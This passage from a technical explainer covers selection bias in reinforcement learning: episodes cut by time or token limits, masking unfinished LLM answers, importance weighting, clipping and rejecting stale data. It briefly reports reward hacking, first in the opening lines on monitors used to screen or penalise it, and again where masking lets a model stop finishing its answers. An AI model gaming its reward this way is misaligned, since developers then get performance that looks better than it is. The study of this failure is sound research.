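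Easier problems also helped on the programming task. Without a monitor, all the runs learned to hack when the model initially solved 20 percent of the training problems, but only 60 percent of runs did when it initially solved 49 percent. Easier problems should also help screening, according to the formula for dropped behaviour, because a starting success rate near one half removes most of the early drift. The programming experiments that varied difficulty used penalties or no monitor, so they didn't test this prediction.

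Wong and colleagues recommend screening over penalties when the monitor is a probe, and more capable models when it is a judge. None of the methods they tested eliminated reward hacking without reducing performance.

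## Episodes cut short

A monitor judges an answer after the model has finished it, but time limits, compute budgets and crashes cut episodes short before anyone knows how they would have turned out. Statisticians call this censoring. For example, a simulator may reset after 1,000 steps while the robot is still walking, or a language model may reach its token limit halfway through a proof.

An episode can also stop because the task is over, as when the robot falls or the model gives its answer. A real ending and a cut can look identical in the data, since both appear as the last transition. But no more reward is available after a real ending, and the agent could usually have collected more if the episode had not been cut.

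### Mistaking a cut for an ending

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, never falls, and has a discount factor of 0.99. The value of its state is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If the simulator resets after 100 steps and the learner treats the reset as the end of the task, the return from the start of an episode is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 63.4

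The missing 36.6 is the discounted reward from after the reset. Running more episodes won't recover it, because every episode stops at the same point.

The error is larger if the learner can't tell how much time has passed. It then averages over every step of the episode, including the last few, when almost no reward remains before the cutoff. In this example, a Monte Carlo learner would settle on 37.2, and one that bootstraps one step at a time on 50.3. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the return from the start would be almost exactly 100, but both learned values would still be 9 or 10 percent too low.

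Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call their repair *partial-episode bootstrapping*. The learner moves its estimate toward

r, if the task really ended

r + γ V(s′), otherwise, including when time ran out

For a whole return, the repair is to add the discounted value of the last state, which in the example gives 63.4 + 0.366 × 100 = 100. The same rule works when a crash, an exhausted budget or anything else outside the task cuts the episode short.

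The repair can change which behaviour the learner prefers. Pardo and colleagues used a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, and every episode stopped after three steps. When Q-learning treated the time limit as an ending, it headed for the closer goal. With the repair, it always headed for the goal worth 50, even from cells too far away to reach it in one training episode.

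They also trained PPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Trained on episodes of only 200 steps, the version with the repair learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps the version with the repair reached far more targets than standard PPO.

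A false ending makes the learner undervalue a state if the missing rewards are positive and overvalue it if they are negative. In a maze where every step gives a reward of -1, running out of time seems to the learner to prevent further penalties. Pardo and colleagues tested a maze of this kind in which an earlier study had found that large replay buffers hurt Q-learning. With the repair, learning was much faster and buffer size hardly mattered. They attribute the problem with large buffers to old transitions, which reflect how often time ran out under the learner's past behavior, not its current behavior.

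The accuracy of bootstrapping depends on the value estimate for the last state. The learner can form a good estimate if it also reaches similar states early in other episodes and sees what follows, so Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states. If episodes are always cut short in the same state, as when a human always intervened in Armstrong's dangerous state, the learner has no data on what would have followed.

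### When the clock is part of the task

Some tasks do end when time runs out. In those tasks, adding the value of a future that will never happen would be a mistake, and the learner instead needs to know how much time is left. In one example from Pardo and colleagues, staying put earns nothing, while jumping earns 1 but lands the learner in a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. A learner that doesn't know how much time is left can do no better than never jumping.

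In Hopper with a 300-step limit, a PPO agent that could see the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This is the right behaviour for a task that ends after 300 steps, but it would make a robot that should keep going fall over.

On several standard walking tasks, PPO without a clock at first did as well as PPO with one, then levelled off. As the learner improved, it reached the time limit more often, so it saw more episodes in which similar states had very different returns.

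### Discarding the unfinished episodes

An engineer could avoid classifying the cuts by deleting every episode that ran out of time. In a task where lasting longer is better, this deletes the best episodes.

Suppose a robot balancing a pole can start with a gentle push or a hard one. After a gentle push, the pole settles nine times in ten and would stay up until step 1,000. Otherwise it falls at step 20. After a hard push, the pole always falls at step 60. Each step earns an undiscounted reward of 1, and a time limit ends any episode still running at step 100.

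| Treatment of episodes that run out of time | Estimate for the gentle push | Estimate for the hard push |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap from an accurate value for the last state | 902 | 60 |
| Treat the cut as an ending | 92 | 60 |
| Delete the episode | 20 | 60 |

The first row gives the true values. Treating the cut as an ending makes the gentle push look about ten times worse than it is, but still better than the hard one. Deletion reverses the ranking, because the only gentle pushes left in the data are the failures. If the robot became perfect at balancing, deletion would leave no data. In the maze, where long episodes are bad, deletion instead makes the task look easier than it is, because it removes the runs in which the learner got lost.

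### Cuts that come at random

Deleting episodes that were cut short causes bias even if the cuts have nothing to do with what the learner does. Suppose the computer has a 1 percent chance of crashing at every step and that, without crashes, half of all episodes would last 10 steps and half would last 100. About 90 percent of the short episodes finish before a crash, but only 37 percent of the long ones do, so the finished episodes average 36 steps instead of 55.

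Roughly speaking, a cut is *ignorable* if its probability, given everything recorded so far, doesn't depend on what would have happened next. The crashes meet this condition, so a learner that keeps every step before the crash and learns from one transition at a time will be unbiased. Pruning interrupted steps worked for El Mhamdi and colleagues for the same reason. Deleting the earlier steps as well causes the bias, because whether a whole episode survives depends on its length.

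If the learner needs complete episodes, it can weight each one by the inverse of the probability that it is not cut short. A 10-step episode then gets a weight of 1 / 0.904 = 1.11 and a 100-step episode gets 1 / 0.366 = 2.73, which brings the average back to 55.

Goldberg and Kosorok (2012) apply this correction to medical trials in *Q-learning with censored data*. In their example, a cancer patient may go through several rounds of therapy. Each round is one stage of the decision problem, and its reward is how long it lasts while the patient is alive. Some patients leave the study, so the full length of their last stage is unknown. Discarding only the unfinished stage would cause bias here, because longer stages have higher rewards and are more likely to be cut off.

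Their algorithm works backward from the last stage and chooses each Qₜ to minimize the average of

[δₜ / S(Uₜ)] × [Rₜ + max Qₜ₊₁ − Qₜ]²

Here Rₜ is the length of stage t, and δₜ is 1 if the patient was still in the study when that stage ended and 0 otherwise. Uₜ is the total time to the end of stage t, and S(u) is the probability of staying in the study until time u. If half of participants would have left by 24 months, a patient still in the study whose stage ended then counts twice. Because δₜ equals 1 with probability S(Uₜ), the weight δₜ/S(Uₜ) averages 1 for stages of every length, which removes the bias toward short ones.

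Goldberg and Kosorok estimate S from the data using the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time somebody leaves, they calculate the fraction of remaining participants who stay, then multiply these fractions together.

The correction assumes that leaving the study is independent of a patient's health and survival time. If patients tend to leave when they get sicker, these weights are wrong. The correction also requires a minimum probability of staying until the end of the period of interest, so Goldberg and Kosorok maximize survival time only up to a fixed horizon.

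Goldberg and Kosorok tested the method on a simulated three-year trial with an aggressive treatment and a milder one. With up to 30 percent of patients leaving early, the learned rules gave an average survival of around 17 months and beat every fixed sequence of treatments. The best possible rule gave 17.85 months. They attribute the gap to their use of linear functions for Q.

Weighting requires some participants to stay to the end, so it can't fix a hard time limit. If every episode stops at step 100, none run longer that could be given extra weight. The learner then has to bootstrap, or the designers must accept a goal that ends at the limit.

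### Answers that hit the token limit

When a language model reaches its token limit before giving an answer, the grader usually scores the attempt as wrong. Developers can instead *mask* the attempt, leaving it out of the update. They call this overlong filtering.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, explain what happens if unfinished answers score zero. Let p be the probability that the model finishes its answer to a problem, and q its accuracy when it does. The average reward is

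J = p × q

so the model can earn more by finishing more often or by being right more often. A model that finishes 60 percent of its answers and gets 70 percent of those right earns 0.42. If it finishes 90 percent but gets only 60 percent of them right, it earns 0.54.

He and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At first, about 40 percent of answers hit the limit. Over the next 100 steps, overall accuracy on the training problems rose, mainly because far fewer answers hit the limit. Meanwhile, accuracy on finished answers fell sharply, and only later began to recover. This fall may exaggerate any loss of skill, since the additional answers that finished probably came from harder problems.

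Scoring unfinished answers as zero taught the model to write shorter answers, but this didn't do lasting harm. When He and colleagues tested the model with a 32K limit after this stage, it was about as accurate on AIME 2024 as before, and its average answer had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. When they raised the training limit, its answers grew longer again and its accuracy improved.

They also compared this treatment with two kinds of masking:

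| Treatment of unfinished answers | Share of answers that hit the limit | Accuracy of finished answers | Overall training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | Fell sharply | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Mask, but count as zero in the baseline | In between | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Mask and leave out of the baseline | Rose | Rose | Fell |

The objective in the last row is q alone, as expected from the algebra for dropped samples, so the model gains nothing by finishing. He et al. describe the result as a form of reward hacking. All three models were equally accurate on AIME 2024 with a 32K limit at test time, so they chose not to mask.

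### Keeping unfinished answers in the critic's data

The same problem arises in PPO, where a critic supplies the baseline. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on open-ended programming problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. When they removed unfinished answers from the training of both the policy and the critic, the finished answers improved, but the share of unfinished ones approached 100 percent. On mathematics problems, the share also rose and the overall reward got worse. Without any filter, the reward repeatedly collapsed.

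The most stable of the three options was to mask unfinished answers for the policy but keep them in the critic's data. Suppose a model finishes half of its answers and gets 60 percent of those right. A critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.6, so the advantages of finished answers average zero. A critic trained on all answers predicts 0.3. A right answer then has an advantage of +0.7 and a wrong one −0.3. The average over finished answers is +0.3, so the update pushes the model toward finishing.

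With this option, unfinished answers still spiked and reward dropped near step 160. Keeping the unfinished answers also makes the critic's data noisier, and Zhou and colleagues found that problems with very variable rewards could dominate its updates. Their full method gives those problems less weight and uses smaller batches for the critic. It stayed stable on programming, mathematics and search tasks, and its best scores were 2 to 15 percent higher than those of standard PPO.

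### Why studies disagree about masking

*DAPO* argues for masking because when a model reasons well but runs out of space, scoring the attempt as a failure penalizes the good reasoning. In the paper's experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, adding masking to GRPO made training more stable and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36 percent.

DAPO also introduced a gradual length penalty to train the model to finish before it reaches the limit. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises steadily to 1 at the hard limit of 20,480. A correct answer normally earns 1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. Adding this penalty after another change to the algorithm raised accuracy from 38 to 41 percent.

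Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how many answers hit the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares training with and without masking at four successive limits. Masking clearly helped at 8K, where about 30 percent of answers initially hit the limit. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without masking scored 1.2 percentage points higher on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and 1.5 and 2.9 points higher on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

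When both models could write up to 64K tokens at test time, the gaps on the mathematics tests shrank to 0.6 and 0.3 points. This suggests that masking had left the model prone to writing too much, which mattered less when the limit was higher. The gaps on the programming tests were still 1.0 and 3.0 points, so length doesn't fully explain the difference between the models.

It also doesn't explain why masking helped at 8K in this study but not in the one by He and colleagues, where an even larger share of answers hit the limit. The two teams started from different models and used different problems. On a number puzzle called CountDown, *VL Norm* (2025) found that neither masking nor DAPO's gradual penalty helped. Masking produced the longest answers, and the penalty produced the shortest.

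### Masking only some unfinished answers

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tried a compromise for models that write code. They mask an answer only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It reached the maximum length.
- The grader didn't find it incorrect, so it was either right or incomplete.
- It wasn't stuck in a loop, which they check by comparing its last 128 tokens with the 128 before them.
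- A random draw selected it, with a fixed probability such as 30 percent.

The other unfinished answers keep their usual advantages, so the model still has some reason to finish and to avoid repeating itself.

The more answers Li and colleagues masked, the faster the model's answers lengthened and lost variety, and the closer they came to the length limit. Accuracy peaked early and then declined under heavy masking, but peaked later and higher under lighter masking. The conditional version was more stable than masking everything or masking nothing, and ended with higher accuracy.

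Masking 30 percent of the eligible answers made length grow about as fast as masking all unfinished answers, even though most of the penalties remained. This may be because longer reasoning earns enough extra reward to outweigh them. The paper's headline result, a relative improvement of up to 17.6 percent over strong baselines, comes from combining conditional masking with changes to the sampling temperature and the limits on each update, so it doesn't measure the effect of masking alone.

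Pardo and colleagues' distinction between kinds of time limit applies to these choices too. If users will face the same token limit, an unfinished answer is a failure and should score zero. If the developers plan to raise the limit later, it is only a training convenience, and the ideal score would be the chance that the answer would eventually have been right.

That chance is hard to estimate by bootstrapping. A hopping robot can be in nearly the same position at step 20 and step 200, so the data include what follows from that position. But a language model's state is the entire text so far, and the data never include a continuation of a text that fills the limit, so a critic would have to extrapolate from shorter texts.

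### Saving unfinished answers for later

If the problem is waiting time rather than length itself, the system can pause long answers instead of ending them. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests more answers than it needs. In the paper's experiments, it requested 512, stopped generation once 256 were complete, and stored the unfinished ones to continue at the next step.

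Discarding the stored answers would have favoured short ones. Suppose a model answers a problem in 2,000 tokens half the time, with 40 percent accuracy, and in 10,000 tokens the other half, with 80 percent accuracy. If the system kept only the half of the answers that finished first, it would train almost entirely on the short ones and learn little about the more accurate approach.

APRIL generated 22.5 percent more tokens per second on average than a system that waited for every answer. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 2.1 percentage points higher on average across twelve comparisons, but most of that gain came from two comparisons in which the standard system did poorly. The average gain in the other ten was about 0.4 points, so it is safer to conclude only that pausing didn't reduce accuracy. The drawback is that part of each resumed answer was generated by an older version of the policy.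 About 40 percent of the tokens in later steps came from earlier ones.

### Fast finishers in asynchronous training

In fully asynchronous systems, one group of processors generates answers continuously while another trains on whatever has finished. Every answer eventually arrives, but short ones arrive first. If generation starts with equal numbers of one-minute and ten-minute answers, everything that finishes in the first nine minutes will be short.

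*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model built for long tasks, warns that if the system trained on answers in the order they finished, the first batches would contain too many short ones, and the model could learn a false connection between length and reward. For example, if the short answers are mostly quick successes on easy problems, the model might learn to keep its answers short on hard problems too.

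The bias should fade once long answers start to arrive, because the system then finishes each kind of answer as often as it starts it. It can persist if the system also rejects answers from old policies, since long answers are more likely to be out of date by the time they finish.

To address the problem, Solar Open 2 generates several times as many answers as a batch needs before the first update, which gives the long ones time to finish. It then sorts the stored answers by length, divides them into bins, and draws from every bin to build each batch. Within a bin, it uses the oldest answers first so that fewer expire.

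They also remove attempts that failed because of a crash or file-system error in the environment. If more than half of the attempts at a problem remain, they duplicate some of them to restore the group's original size. Otherwise they drop the whole group. This is reasonable if the crashes have nothing to do with the model, although longer attempts are still more likely to be removed because they have more time to crash. But if the model caused the crash, for example by using up all the memory, removing the attempt also removes the training signal that would discourage it from doing so again.

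*Frontis-MA1* (2026) checks for a related bias in a model trained to build machine-learning systems. Asynchronous training cut the average time per step from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes, but it could have favoured tasks that finish or fail quickly. In two representative runs, the number of steps that used each task stayed within two steps of the median, and the variation between tasks was only about 2 percent.

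These counts cover whole runs, so quick tasks could still have dominated the early batches. They also don't show whether the system favoured short attempts within a task. That is less likely, because the system sends a group of attempts to the trainer only when the whole group is complete.

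## Reweighting, clipping and rejecting old data

Importance weights can correct for answers from an older version of the policy, without discarding any of them. But engineers usually clip extreme weights or reject the answers that carry them, and both practices reintroduce selection bias.

### Judging one policy by another's runs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced. Call the policy of interest the target policy, π, and the behaviour policy μ. The average return under π is a sum over trajectories, and we can multiply and divide each term by the trajectory's probability under μ:

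E_π[G] = Σ P_π(τ) G(τ) = Σ P_μ(τ) × [P_π(τ) / P_μ(τ)] × G(τ) = E_μ[wG]

A trajectory's probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment behaves the same way under both policies, so its part cancels and leaves the importance weight

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

Suppose we want to use the coin-tosser's runs from S1 in the corridor to estimate the value of a policy that moves down nine times in ten. A run straight down gets a weight of (0.9/0.5)³ = 5.83, and a run that leaves by the top on its first move gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The plain average of the returns is 0.17, while the weighted average is 0.69, the correct value for the new policy.

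The estimate is unbiased, but its variance grows quickly with the length of the episode. If the two policies differ in the same way at each of H steps, then

E_μ[w²] = (Σₐ π(a)² / μ(a))^H

As a rule of thumb, it takes this many logged runs to provide as much information as one run from π. The table compares data from a coin-tossing policy with two target policies.

| Steps per run | Target moves down 55% of the time | Target moves down 90% of the time |
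|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 141 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 3 × 10²¹ |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | about 10²¹⁵ |

In a task of exactly ten steps, a run of ten "down" moves has a weight of 357. It occurs on average once in 1,024 runs when a coin toss picks each move, but it makes up 35 percent of runs under the policy that picks "down" 90 percent of the time. A log of 500 coin-toss runs will more likely than not contain no example of it.

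*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named the problem by analogy with the curse of dimensionality. A partial remedy is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to the step where it is received, since later actions can't affect it. This often reduces the variance, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that it doesn't always. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* instead weights each state and action by how often the target policy visits it relative to the policy that collected the data. That avoids the long product, but the learner has to estimate the visit frequencies without knowing how the environment works.

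### Trading variance for bias

A single choice between left and right is enough to compare the other estimators. Going left gives a reward of 0 and going right gives a reward of 1. The behaviour policy goes left with probability 0.9 and the target policy goes right with probability 0.9, so the target policy's true value is 0.9. A logged "left" has a weight of 1/9 and a logged "right" has a weight of 9.

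If K of ten logged choices went right, the ordinary estimate is 0.9K. It averages 0.9, but any one log gives 0, 0.9, 1.8 or more, even though no reward exceeds 1. The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the total weight instead of the number of runs:

Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For K = 0, 1 and 2, weighted importance sampling gives 0, 0.90 and 0.95. Its estimate stays within the range of the observed returns and usually varies less than that of ordinary importance sampling, but it is biased, as *TBQ(σ)* (2019) notes. With one logged choice, the weight cancels and the estimate averages 0.1, the value of the behaviour policy. With ten choices it averages 0.60, and with a hundred 0.89. The bias pulls the estimate toward the behaviour policy's value and shrinks as data accumulate.

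The *doubly robust* estimator starts from predicted rewards q(a) and uses the weighted data only to correct the predictions:

Σₐ π(a) q(a) + average of w [r − q(a)]

Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for left and 0.7 for right. Its predictions alone give an estimate of 0.65. The weighted errors average 0.9 × (1/9) × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 9 × 0.3 = 0.25, which brings the total to 0.9. The estimator is unbiased if the predictions are correct, even with wrong weights, or if the weights are correct and the predictions come from separate data, however poor they are. If both are wrong, some bias remains. For example, cutting the weight of "right" from 9 to 1 lowers the average estimate from 0.9 to 0.66.

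The variance also falls, because the weight of 9 now multiplies an error of 0.3 instead of a reward of 1. For one logged choice, the standard deviation drops from 2.7 to 0.8. *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) gives a multi-step version, which it describes as importance sampling with value estimates as a baseline.

### Undoing a known filter

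A filter changes the proportions of trajectories just as a different policy does, so the same formula corrects it. If the keep rule retains trajectory τ with probability k(τ), the kept data contain τ with probability P(τ) k(τ) / E[k], and the importance weight is

P(τ) / P(τ | kept) = E[k] / k(τ)

The constant E[k] cancels in the self-normalised estimate, leaving a weight of 1/k(τ), the same kind that Goldberg and Kosorok give to patients who stay in a trial. The faulty sensor in the corridor loses half of the runs that leave by the top, so each remaining one counts twice, and the estimate for S1 returns from 0.27 to 0.17.

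Reweighting cannot recover runs that the rule always discards, such as those through Armstrong's dangerous state. Likewise, if the behaviour policy never goes right, its log contains no information about the payoff there. The ordinary importance-sampling estimate then counts the missing payoff as zero, the self-normalised estimate sets it equal to the payoff on the left, and the doubly robust estimate uses the model's prediction.

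The average weight gives some warning when the data don't cover the target policy's behaviour. As the log grows, the average converges to the share of that behaviour that the behaviour policy could have produced. This share should be 1, so an average of 0.1 suggests that 90 percent of what the target policy does lies outside the data.

### Clipping is a soft filter

An engineer who clips weights at c replaces w with min(w, c). The result is

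E_μ[min(w, c) G] = E_π[min(1, c/w) G]

The right-hand side describes filtering the target policy's own runs, keeping each with probability min(1, c/w). When w exceeds c, the more the target policy favours a run compared with the old policy, the more likely the filter is to remove it. If training has improved the policy, the removed runs tend to be the better ones, so clipping makes the policy look worse than it is.

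With c = 1 in the two-action example, the filter keeps every run that goes left but only one in nine that go right. The kept runs in each direction make up 0.1 of the target's runs, so half of the kept runs go left and the average return is 0.5.

Whether clipping changes what a learner ends up believing depends on where the weight enters the update. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, describe a training system in which many programs act in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. By the time the experience arrives, the learner may be several updates ahead. The system's correction method, V-trace, estimates state values with two clipped ratios:

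V(xₛ) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻ˢ (cₛ … cₜ₋₁) ρₜ [rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)]

Here ρₜ is the ratio for the current action, clipped at one level, and the c's are the ratios for the actions before it, clipped at another.

In the example, there is only one action, so only ρ matters. Learning stops when the average weighted error is zero:

0.9 × (1/9) × (0 − V) + 0.1 × 1 × (1 − V) = 0

The solution is V = 0.5, although the true value is 0.9. More data from the same behaviour policy won't change this. Espeholt and colleagues show that V-trace converges to the value of a policy between the behaviour policy μ and the target policy π. This policy picks each action with probability proportional to min(c μ(a), π(a)), where c is now the clip on ρ.

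| Clip on ρ | Policy that V-trace evaluates (left, right) | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.75 |
| 9 or more | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 |

A bias of this size can change behaviour. If another state reliably gave a reward of 0.7, a learner that clips at 1 would prefer it to this one. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because each actor in IMPALA copies the latest policy before it starts a new trajectory. If the behaviour policy goes right 50 percent of the time and the target policy 55 percent, the learned value is 0.53 instead of 0.55.

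Retrace, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, also clips ratios at 1 but converges on the correct values. It learns action values, and it starts from an action the learner has already taken, so the first reward needs no weight:

Q(x, a) + E_μ Σₜ γᵗ (c₁ … cₜ) [rₜ + γ Σ_b π(b | xₜ₊₁) Q(xₜ₊₁, b) − Q(xₜ, aₜ)]

The sum over b uses the target policy's exact probabilities for the next action. Once the action values are correct, the bracket therefore averages to zero after every state and action, whichever policy chose the action. Clipping only scales this zero average, so it doesn't change the correct values. In the example, Retrace learns 0 for left and 1 for right, and the target policy's value is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

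V-trace lacks this property because a state value averages over actions. At the correct value of 0.9, going left gives an error of −0.9 and going right an error of +0.1. These errors cancel only if each action has its full weight.

Munos and colleagues prove that the correct values remain Retrace's solution for any c between zero and the full ratio, at least when the learner stores its estimates in a table, so clipping only slows learning. If the two policies differed this much at every step, the clipped ratio would average 0.2, and a reward five steps away would get a weight of about 0.0003. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) points out that once a step has cut the product of clipped ratios, later steps can't restore it. The c's in V-trace also affect only the speed of learning.

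### Why language models train on mismatched data

Language models can train on mismatched data even without any delay. Most systems generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace the mismatch in token probabilities between the training and inference programs to rounding, since the programs add the same numbers in different orders. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and a rounding difference can change which ones it uses. The token's probability might then be 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. Experiments in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) show that such differences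 alone can destabilize training.

Small differences in token ratios also compound over long answers. If the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, a one-standard-deviation increase in their sum multiplies a 1,000-token answer's weight by 1.9 and a 10,000-token answer's by 7.4. *P1-VL* (2026), a report on models for physics problems, notes that this makes it hard to set one rejection threshold for tasks of different lengths.

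Clipping token by token avoids the product, but it has problems of its own:

- It doesn't correct for how earlier tokens changed the text that the model reached.
- PPO's clip applies only in some cases. If a token in a bad answer has a ratio of 900, PPO doesn't limit the update.
- A fixed cap puts most of its bias on tokens the model was unsure about, according to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One reason is that a small change Δ in a token's logit changes the logarithm of its probability by about (1 − p)Δ. For a token with probability 0.95 that is 0.05Δ, but for one with probability 0.05 it is 0.95Δ.

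In the experiments in *Beyond Precision* (2026), clipping and rejection sometimes delayed a collapse but did not prevent it. PPO's critic also needs correcting. *BRACE* (2026) shows that in asynchronous training the critic learns the value of the old policy, which distorts the advantages.

### A rule that rejects long answers

Li, Liu and colleagues argue for rejecting whole answers. Their method, trust region masking, compares the two programs' probabilities over the full vocabulary at every token and drops the answer if they diverge by more than a threshold at any token.

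The argument rests on a bound on how far the training objective can differ from the true change in reward. For answers of 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound is 1,677, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under further assumptions, the new bounds reduce this to 4.1, which is still about four times the full range of the reward.

The threshold is the same for every answer, but a longer answer has more chances to break it. If each token does so independently with probability p, an answer of T tokens survives with probability

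(1 − p)^T ≈ exp(−pT)

With p = 0.0001, about 90 percent of 1,000-token answers survive, compared with 37 percent of 10,000-token answers. With p = 0.001, the figures are 37 percent and 0.005 percent. Suppose a model solves problems with a 1,000-token method half the time and a 10,000-token method the other half. At the lower p, the long method makes up only 29 percent of the surviving answers. The rule discards correct long answers no more often than wrong ones, but the model learns less from both, and so learns less about problems that need long reasoning.

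Li, Liu and colleagues identify this bias themselves and propose scores that average over the answer instead of looking for its worst token. The simplest is

(1/T) Σₜ |ρₜ − 1|

where ρₜ is the token's ratio. They suggest rejecting answers that score above a threshold between 0.03 and 0.10. The chance of acceptance then stays roughly constant with length, or slightly favours long answers, because averages over more tokens vary less.

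But an average can hide an extreme token. A single ratio of 900 adds 0.9 to the score of a 1,000-token answer, which fails, but only 0.09 to that of a 10,000-token answer, which might pass. The paper's experiments showed stable training with the worst-token rule and with a rule based on average divergence, but they didn't test these length-neutral scores.

A low rejection rate doesn't guarantee a small bias. If the rejected answers are only 1 percent of those stored but each has a weight of 50, they represent half of what the current model would write. Li, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping acceptance above 70 percent, but only as a sign that the mismatch is under control.

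How a rule measures mismatch can matter more than how much data it rejects. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a common rule that takes the geometric mean of the token ratios. Ratios of 10 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 1, so an answer can pass even if every token's probability has changed greatly. The paper's own rule averages the absolute values of the log-ratios, so opposite changes can't cancel. The table gives average percentage accuracy on four mathematics tests.

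| Rule | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra filter | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Mask individual tokens (IcePop) | 36.9 | 57.9 |
| Trust region masking | 54.8 | 66.9 |
| Geometric mean | 61.6 | 67.3 |
| CARM | 63.5 | 70.4 |

Trust region masking rejected more answers than CARM but performed worse. Trust region masking's length bias may be part of the reason, since CARM averages its score over tokens. The ranking also depends on the task. In programming, masking individual tokens did better than trust region masking.

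### Rejecting the stalest answers

Asynchronous systems can also reject answers by age, measured in policy updates. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the updates that happen while the model writes an answer from those that happen while the finished answer waits for training. Waiting time depends mostly on how many answers are in the queue, while writing time depends on the answer's length, and harder problems tend to need longer answers.

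A rule that rejects the stalest answers can remove hard problems first. Suppose a model attempts easy and hard problems equally often, and solves 80 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones. Its average reward is 0.50. If the filter rejects 10 percent of the easy attempts and 60 percent of the hard ones, the average reward of the remaining attempts is 0.62, although the model hasn't improved.

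In September 2026, Li, Ling and colleagues reported signs of this effect. Late in training, a model trained with age-based rejection earned more reward than one trained synchronously under otherwise identical settings, but scored lower on the validation tests. In a separate experiment with a fixed policy, problems with lower success rates tended to have staler answers. The team concludes that easier data may partly explain the higher training reward. The evidence is indirect because the two observations come from different tasks.

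The PACE method counts waiting time in full but discounts writing time if the current model would still give the early part of the answer a similar probability. It rejects answers only when too many are waiting. The table shows the best average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics tests within 300 training steps.

| Training method | Reasoning only (8B model) | With a code tool (4B model) |
|---|---|---|
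| Synchronous | 41.1 | 45.1 |
| Asynchronous, no rejection | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| Reject by age | 39.2 | 45.8 |
| PACE | 41.3 | 47.9 |

Rejecting data by age introduced bias but still worked much better than training on all of it. PACE improved results further and, in a timing comparison, took 28 seconds per step, compared with 97 for synchronous training.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes masking only the tokens that are too old. This keeps the newer part of a long answer, but the dropped tokens will mostly come from the beginnings of answers that took a long time to write. *DORA* (2026) avoids age-based rejection by limiting how far generation can run ahead of training. Each answer comes from a single version of the model, and the system collects all the answers from the oldest version before it moves on. This keeps slow answers in the data but adds some waiting.

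### Taking smaller steps instead

A few heavily weighted answers make an update unreliable, but the learner can respond by taking a smaller step instead of removing them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues' method in *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) measures the problem with the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Eight answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one answer has a weight of 8 and the other seven have weights of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 2. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the effective sample size collapsed shortly before training collapsed.

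Their method multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size relative to its value in synchronous training. In the example, if the synchronous value is 8, the step is half as long. The method also chooses the baseline that minimizes the variance of the update:

b = Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖² Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖²

where gᵢ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Answers that would move the policy most therefore count most in the baseline.

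With data up to 12 updates old, training on grade-school mathematics collapsed under the clipping and rejection methods the team tried, but it remained stable under their own method. In another test, training with their method stayed stable with data up to 128 updates old. On harder mathematics with a code tool and a lag of two updates, their method reached 27.8 percent accuracy in 169 GPU-hours, while synchronous training reached 26.7 percent in 420 GPU-hours.

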